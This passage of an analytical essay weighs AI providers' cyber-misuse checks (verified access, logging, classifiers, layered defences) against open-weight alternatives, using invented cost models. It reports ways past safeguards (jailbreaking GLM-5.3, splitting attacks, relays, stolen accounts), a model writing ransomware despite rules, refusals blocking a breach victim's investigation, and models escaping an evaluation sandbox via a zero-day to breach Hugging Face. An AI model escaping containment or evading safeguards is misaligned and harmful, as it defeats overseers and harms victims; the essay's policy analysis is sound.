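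Suppose, with invented figures, that 200 firms each fill their 75 places, giving 15,000 people a model that writes exploits. If 0.1% of them are dishonest, that is 15 people. Logs would help identify an employee who attacked a company that wasn't a client, but the employee could still start the attack unless the firm's network controls, the model or a classifier stopped it.

### Researchers without an employer

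Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observed that AI companies now help decide which defenders can use the most advanced abilities. Independent researchers have the most to lose, since neither company normally gives individuals access to its tier for offensive work.

Anthropic accepts bug-bounty hunters into Defense Access, but it lists penetration testing and exploit-writing under Red Team Access, which they can't get without an organisation, even if they have a website owner's permission. An approved testing firm can use the model for both without showing Anthropic that a particular owner has agreed.

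Providers can exclude organisations for reasons unrelated to their skill or honesty. Anthropic considers the laws of the country where an organisation operates, including the risk that someone could force it to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These concerns are sensible, but a good security firm can do little about its country's laws.

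To reduce the burden, Anthropic aims to answer Defense Access applications within two days and lets rejected applicants reapply after seven. It is also giving $35 million in credits to organisations that help secure open-source software, and letting other companies build Mythos into their security products. Researchers can get useful results from these products, but can't question the model directly to follow an unexpected lead. Some researchers will use open-weight models instead.

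### What the provider keeps

A provider can't investigate misuse without records. Anthropic kept customers' data for 30 days with Fable 5 and admitted that this had "real costs" in its dealings with customers. Its verification programme also requires members to let Anthropic retain data, except for some organisations that are already exempt.

Those records may describe flaws that a penetration tester's client hasn't fixed yet, and the client's contract may forbid the tester to share them. Anyone who stole the provider's records could learn how to attack many companies.

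OpenAI has a separate process from Daybreak approval for customers who want it to store none of their data. Customers with this arrangement generally also need a system called Private Safety Processing to use GPT-6 Cyber through the API. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the records in cloud storage that they control. That would protect clients' secrets better, but if a firm were misusing the model, the evidence would be in the firm's own storage.

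## If determined attackers get through, what do the checks achieve?

A patient attacker can get past every check described so far by renting a relay, rewriting the code, buying an approved account or downloading an open-weight model. Supporters usually reply that the checks still make attacks harder. They argue that attackers differ in skill and budget, that each check adds work or risk, that some attackers therefore give up or have less success, and that defenders gain time to patch.

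The first premise is the least likely to be wrong. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security practitioner Saxe divides attacks into scams against individuals, ransomware against organisations, and campaigns by states or their proxies. A state can pay a team to work on one target for months, while many scammers couldn't write an exploit.

AI narrows that difference. Schneier (2026), in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, argues that the long training needed for a dangerous skill also teaches a code of ethics, which is why doctors rarely commit murder. AI gives people the ability without the training. The people who gain most from it are therefore often the least able to get round a check by themselves, although they can copy someone else's method.

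Saxe also supports the second premise. Until June 2026, attackers who wanted to use the best AI agents had to keep opening fake accounts and get around the model's refusals. The provider also logged their activity, so it could later expose their methods and targets. Saxe thinks these obstacles and the risk of exposure limited attackers' use of AI agents over the previous nine months. This is an expert's impression, as nobody has counted how many attackers were deterred.

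### The most a check can cost an attacker

The third premise depends on what else the attacker could use. An attacker facing a check can evade it or switch to a tool that has no check, and will choose whichever costs less:

```
cost of evasion      =  effort + (chance of detection × loss if detected)
loss from switching  =  gain with restricted model − gain with best unrestricted tool
most a check costs   =  the smaller of these two
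```

Suppose that evading a provider's checks takes $2,000 of effort and carries a 10% chance of detection, which would cost the attacker $40,000 in lost accounts and exposed plans. The expected cost of evasion is then $2,000 + 0.1 × $40,000 = $6,000. The table applies this calculation to two attackers. All the figures are invented.

| | Skilled attacker | Minor attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain with the restricted model | $45,000 | $1,500 |
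| Expected gain with an open-weight model | $25,000 | $700 |
| Loss from switching | $20,000 | $800 |
| Cost of evasion | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Best choice | Evade | Switch |
| What the check costs them | $6,000 | $800 |

If the provider made evasion twice as expensive, the skilled attacker would pay $12,000, but the minor attacker would still lose only $800. Once evasion cost more than $20,000, the skilled attacker would switch too, and a stricter check would achieve nothing more.

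The checks can cost an attacker a lot without protecting victims much. The skilled attacker pays $6,000 and then, unless detected, carries out the same attack with the same model. The minor attacker pays far less but ends up with a worse tool. If their gains reflect how often their attacks succeed, they now succeed about half as often. Neither has given up, since an attacker would do so only if their best remaining option earned less than whatever else they could do with their time.

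The formula assumes that attackers know their options. A teenager who gets one refusal may not know that open-weight models exist, or may lose interest, so a check can hinder an ill-informed attacker more than the formula predicts.

### When the alternative improves

The loss attackers suffer by switching to an unrestricted tool is a measure of uplift, and it shrinks whenever someone releases a better one. It can fall to zero, as it has for Log4Shell, a logging-library flaw that every scanner now detects. On its draft scale for jailbreaks, Anthropic rates a jailbreak that revealed the flaw in December 2021 as serious, but gives the same jailbreak zero for capability gain today. A zero for capability gain ends the scoring, however easy the jailbreak is to use.

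The same can happen to the invented attackers. If a new open-weight model raised the value of the skilled attacker's alternative from $25,000 to $41,000, switching would cost the attacker $4,000, which is less than evasion would cost. The attacker would then leave the restricted model. Any money the provider had spent on raising the cost of evasion above $4,000 would no longer affect them.

A provider should therefore restrict what attackers can't get elsewhere and allow the rest. Anthropic aims to do this with vulnerability finding, but its safety margin also blocks many requests that other models would answer. Blocking those requests does little to hinder an attacker, except by making it harder to get more dangerous requests answered.

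### How far behind are open-weight models?

By late 2026, the best open-weight models were roughly four to seven months behind the best hosted models on offensive cyber work, though the tests used for this estimate measured somewhat different skills.

| Open-weight model | Weights available | Comparable hosted model | Delay at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, short tasks | June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
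| GLM-5.2, simulated network | June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3, index of cyber tests | August 2026 | Between GPT-5.4, March 2026, and GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 4 to 5 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, harder simulated networks | November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | 5 months |

The GLM-5.2 results come from the AI Security Institute (AISI). Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes 70 short tasks, including finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI has more confidence in the short-task results because it had fewer simulated networks to test on. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also found GLM-5.2's cyber skills similar to those of Opus 4.6 in a separate assessment.

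The GLM-5.3 comparison uses an index from the research group Epoch AI. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 at 157 and GPT-5.5 at 162. The best hosted models had reached 171 by October. Some scores rest on only a few tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a longer delay than the table because it measures from October, not from GLM-5.3's release. Both figures are right, because an open-weight model is closest to the hosted models on the day it appears and then falls further behind until the next one.

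Kimi K3.1 Pro completed a full attack on a small simulated company in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 did so in two of ten. With so few attempts, the difference could easily be luck. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, adds that each successful Kimi attack cost about $42 and that the model refused nothing. Mythos 5 was only a modest improvement on Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, so it would also be fair to say that the open-weight model lagged Anthropic by seven months.

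The delay may be shorter for simply finding flaws. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found GLM-5.2 about as good as leading US models at investigating attacks and discovering vulnerabilities. GLM-5.2 rivalled GPT-5.5, released just two months earlier, at roughly half the cost.

The delay used to be longer for the hardest exploits. In summer tests reported by the US standards agency NIST, the open-weight Kimi K3 never took full control of a target program in 41 attempts, while the most capable models succeeded in 20 of 41 on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that the providers' own classifiers may partly explain this gap. Developers can train a model on another model's answers (distillation), but Claude's classifiers block advanced attack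 requests, so the training data would contain few answers to them.

If this is right, the checks also increase the loss from switching by making the free alternative worse. But this is still a hypothesis about one model, and the advantage seems not to have lasted. By September, GLM-5.3 was taking full control in Anthropic's exploit test nearly as often as Mythos Preview.

Attackers can also make up some of the delay by spending more on computing. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* covers a Lyptus Research study that measured models by how long the tasks they could complete would take a human. That length had been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024. Open models trailed by about 5.7 months, so they could handle tasks about half as long.

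But giving the hosted model GPT-5.3 Codex ten million tokens instead of two million raised its limit from 3.1 hours to 10.5. At that doubling rate, the gain equals about ten months of progress. If open-weight models benefit similarly, an attacker who paid for longer runs could more than make up the delay relative to a hosted model on a small budget, though a defender could pay for longer runs too.

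Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to gain the abilities of today's best hosted models in 2027. So a check introduced now on the newest skills would probably delay attackers by about half a year, and a check on ordinary vulnerability finding by much less.

### What defenders can do with half a year

The last premise of the argument for making attacks harder is that defenders use the delay to patch. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) defend Anthropic's decision to limit access to Mythos Preview on these grounds. They say that trusted organisations used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a similar model. They also accept that such models "have now arrived".

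Finding a flaw helps users only if it is then fixed, and the figure doesn't show how many of the 10,000 have been. The benefit is clearer at Mozilla, which used Mythos to find 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox and fixed them, as Schneier notes in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* Attackers who later obtain an equally good model can't use those flaws against anyone running an up-to-date browser.

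PHP took 81 days to go from the first discovery to a patch. If attackers get a comparable model five months after defenders do, website operators have about ten weeks to install the patch, and many would manage this. But Schneier points out that lots of systems can't be patched and many others never are, so a delay does little for systems such as old factory controllers.

Publishing a patch also helps attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was. Mozilla publishes the code of its security fixes before it ships them to Firefox users. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave the AI model GLM-5.3 only what an attacker could have seen when each version of Firefox came out, and up to 48 hours to build an exploit. It succeeded against all six versions released between September 17 and October 26. The result was a web page that could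 read files on a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking anything.

Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. However, the researchers had spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, including building a realistic test environment. The attacks on the latest versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since fixed. About $100,000 of similar work on Chrome produced no successful attack.

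Delaying attackers protects people only if patches reach them quickly. A defender with six months' notice can still lose that advantage in the few days between publishing a fix and delivering it. An AI provider's checks cannot shorten that gap for a software maker. Ament and colleagues recommend that software makers keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, and that they release updates faster.

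### What the checks cost defenders

Delaying attackers helps only the defenders who can use the better models during the delay. In July 2026 an AI-driven intruder broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The company's security team wanted to use AI to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the team first tried hosted models, which blocked the work because the log was full of real attack commands and exploit code. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished in hours what would usually take days.

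This case complicates the argument that checks are useful because they make attacks harder, since they blocked the victim, who got help from an open-weight model instead. Hugging Face itself says the case is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. It advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an incident, which also keeps stolen passwords and other sensitive data in-house.

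A check on the target might have helped here. Hugging Face could have published a verification code from the provider in its DNS records within minutes, which would have given the provider good evidence that Hugging Face ran the systems in the log. The provider could then have relaxed its blocks for analysing that attack, without helping the user attack anything else.

Smaller interruptions are more common. Helton (2026) describes one in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*. In April 2026 Claude Code refused Helton's request to look for interesting patterns in some new settings of Git, the tool programmers use to track changes. Helton applied to Anthropic's verification programme and waited a few days for approval. That delay matters little for a planned project but a great deal during a break-in.

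In *The safety penalty*, Cisco's Talos threat researchers use that term for this kind of interference and advise security teams to measure how often models refuse them and plan accordingly. OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers* reports that the limits hinder both legitimate network defenders and researchers who study attacks. Some then move to models without restrictions, as the OCaml maintainer Madhavapeddy did. The provider then loses the customer and its record of the work, and the flaw is still found.

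The US government's June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 drew similar complaints. Alex Stamos told Axios (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026) that the order set a precedent against American models doing defensive research. Dozens of other security leaders warned that it could weaken US defences.

A rough calculation can compare these costs with the benefits. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a check takes 100,000 honest users two hours each a year. At $60 an hour, that costs $12 million. The check also pushes 2,000 minor attackers onto an open-weight model, which cuts each one's gain from $1,500 to $700. If victims lose ten times what attackers gain, the check prevents $8,000 of harm per attacker, or $16 million in total, so it is worthwhile.

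If a better open-weight model then raises the attackers' alternative gain from $700 to $1,200, the check prevents only $3,000 of harm per attacker, or $6 million in total. It still costs defenders $12 million, not counting the flaws they would otherwise have fixed. The provider should now loosen the check, even though it has changed nothing itself.

### Saxe's case against restriction

In *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, Saxe argues that the balance already favours openness. When Saxe's employers ran penetration tests, the testers achieved their goals alarmingly often. Saxe concludes that attackers could already break into most networks when they chose, so giving them more zero-days (flaws that the software's maker hasn't yet fixed) adds little. Defenders have a large backlog of repairs and too few people to do them. AI agents could supply the missing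 labour, provided that ordinary security engineers, students and hobbyists can all get the best models and build on them.

As evidence, Saxe points out that AI hadn't produced the surge in successful attacks that would be expected if a shortage of zero-days had been holding attackers back. Saxe also cites earlier disputes over dual-use tools such as Metasploit, a widely used collection of exploits, in which defenders turned out to benefit from open access.

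But the absence of a surge could also mean that the checks were working. In June the strongest models all ran on their providers' computers, where attackers risked exposure, and Saxe's other essay says that this risk did hold them back. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, sceptics note that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, yet its release caused no catastrophe. The same objection applies here, because GPT-5.5 also ran on its provider's computers.

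GLM-5.3 is a better test, because anyone has been able to download it since late August. Its maker, Z.ai, had delayed the release by two weeks to strengthen the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Fasano and colleagues still got past them 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques. Fasano's team works for a competitor, but Ament and colleagues had no refusals when they described their Firefox attacks as a security exercise.

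More than a month after the release, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert saw little public evidence that much had changed. Critical vulnerability disclosures, including the PHP flaws, then surged and reported hacks increased in what some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by the view that releasing such a model speeds up existing trouble rather than creating a new level of risk, but is less comfortable with that view than before. Nobody has shown how much GLM-5.3 contributed to that month's disclosures and hacks, and the researchers who found the PHP flaws mostly used hosted models.

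Lambert adds that an exploit is only one stage of an attack. Someone with the Firefox exploit still has to get people to visit the page, then make money from their files. Saxe similarly argues that no single task holds up most criminal groups, but an AI agent that helps with all their tasks could change their business. Saxe therefore regards GLM-5.2 as an emergency while thinking that zero-days hardly matter.

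If Saxe is right, checks aimed only at vulnerability hunting restrict something attackers already had enough of. Logging and account checks cover the whole attack, from scanning the network to sorting the stolen data, so they probably deter more.

Schneier and Lie supported early access for big software makers but wanted it to reach more specialists. Aisle's replication of Mythos findings with smaller public models suggests that the restriction withheld less than it seemed to. However, reproducing a published finding is easier than making it, since the researcher already knows that a flaw is there. Schneier and Lie also note that models that catch nearly every real bug report plausible flaws in correct code. An attacker using one of these models would need skill to sort through the false alarms.

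Schneier expects the next few years to be more dangerous, because finding and exploiting a flaw seems easier than finding and fixing it. In the longer run, AI should favour defenders by writing safer software. On that view, even a temporary delay to attackers helps, because it shortens the dangerous period. But it helps much less if the checks also slow the people fixing flaws.

### Do several layers multiply the protection?

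Providers rarely rely on a single check. Anthropic lists access controls, training the model to refuse, classifiers and later monitoring. Suppose an identity check, a classifier and the model's training would each stop 90% of attackers. Together they would let through one attacker in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) if their failures were independent, but more if the attackers who beat one check were also likelier to beat the others.

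That calculation is right only if the checks fail independently. In general, the chance that all three fail is:

```
P(A fails) × P(B fails, given A failed) × P(C fails, given A and B failed)
```

A stolen account from a verified-access programme makes the last two terms much larger. The thief passes the identity check, and the provider has already loosened the classifier for that account and perhaps supplied a model trained to refuse less. Suppose that 5% of attackers have such an account and always get through, while the other 95% face three independent checks that together let through 0.1%. The total share that gets through is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5.1%. That is about 51 times the first estimate, and almost all of it comes from stolen accounts.

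In Helton's case, passing the first check seems to have weakened the rest. When Anthropic approved Helton for dual-use work, it said that writing ransomware was still forbidden, but Claude Opus 4.7 wrote some anyway. This was one test on one account, so it doesn't show how often such requests succeeded, and Anthropic has since reorganised the programme.

Other tricks defeat several checks at once. Splitting an attack into small jobs can get past the classifier, the model and a code fingerprint. A relay can get past the domain check, the traffic filter and the model. An attacker who uses an open-weight model avoids all of the provider's checks.

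Attackers can also try more than once. If each attempt has a one-in-1,000 chance of success, the probability that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. The provider has to notice the failed attempts and close the account before the attacker can make many more.

The intruder at Hugging Face, which turned out to be OpenAI's own models, shows what can happen when a layer of protection is missing. OpenAI (2026) says the incident happened during a model evaluation. According to the training organisation SANS, OpenAI was testing two models with their refusals reduced, inside a closed environment whose only way out was a server for downloading software packages. The models found a zero-day in that server and escaped, then used stolen passwords and further zero-days to get into Hugging Face. Reducing the refusals had left the closed environment, with its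 flawed server, as the main safeguard.

Checks on the target are useful because they fail for different reasons than checks on the account. Someone who steals a testing firm's login still can't edit a bank's DNS records. They would also need a relay, which takes extra work and may leave traces. In the invented example, if a target check stopped 80% of the attackers with stolen accounts and nobody else, the share getting through would fall from about 5.1% to 1.1%. A fourth check on identity would have stopped almost none of those attackers.

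### Which attackers are affected

The checks most plausibly stop people who act on impulse and know little about AI. A refusal, a request for a passport or the thought of a permanent record may be enough to deter them. Nobody has measured how many such people there are, and the group will shrink as unrestricted models become easier to use. Saxe estimates that running GLM-5.2 privately takes eight expensive Nvidia chips, so most amateurs would have to rent access. A legitimate host might keep logs too, but Saxe expects criminals to set up services that don't.

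The checks are more likely to slow ransomware groups. These groups can afford to run open-weight models, which are currently only about half a year behind the newest hosted ones. Some will risk using a stolen account to get the newest models. The checks then add to their costs and give the provider a chance to catch them, but don't weaken the attack itself.

States can build or steal models, employ skilled people and wait, so the checks are unlikely to stop them. The checks may still put them at some disadvantage. The group that used Claude against about 30 organisations in 2025 presumably chose it because it was better or more convenient than the alternatives, and its activity on Anthropic's computers exposed the operation. The group could have avoided being exposed that way by running a model as good as Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own machines.

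Checks on vulnerability hunting barely affect people who don't need a vulnerability. Dishonest employees at approved firms already have access, and a target check would stop them only from attacking systems their clients haven't given them permission to test. Scammers who persuade victims to send money rely on a convincing message, so checking source code or DNS records doesn't stop them.
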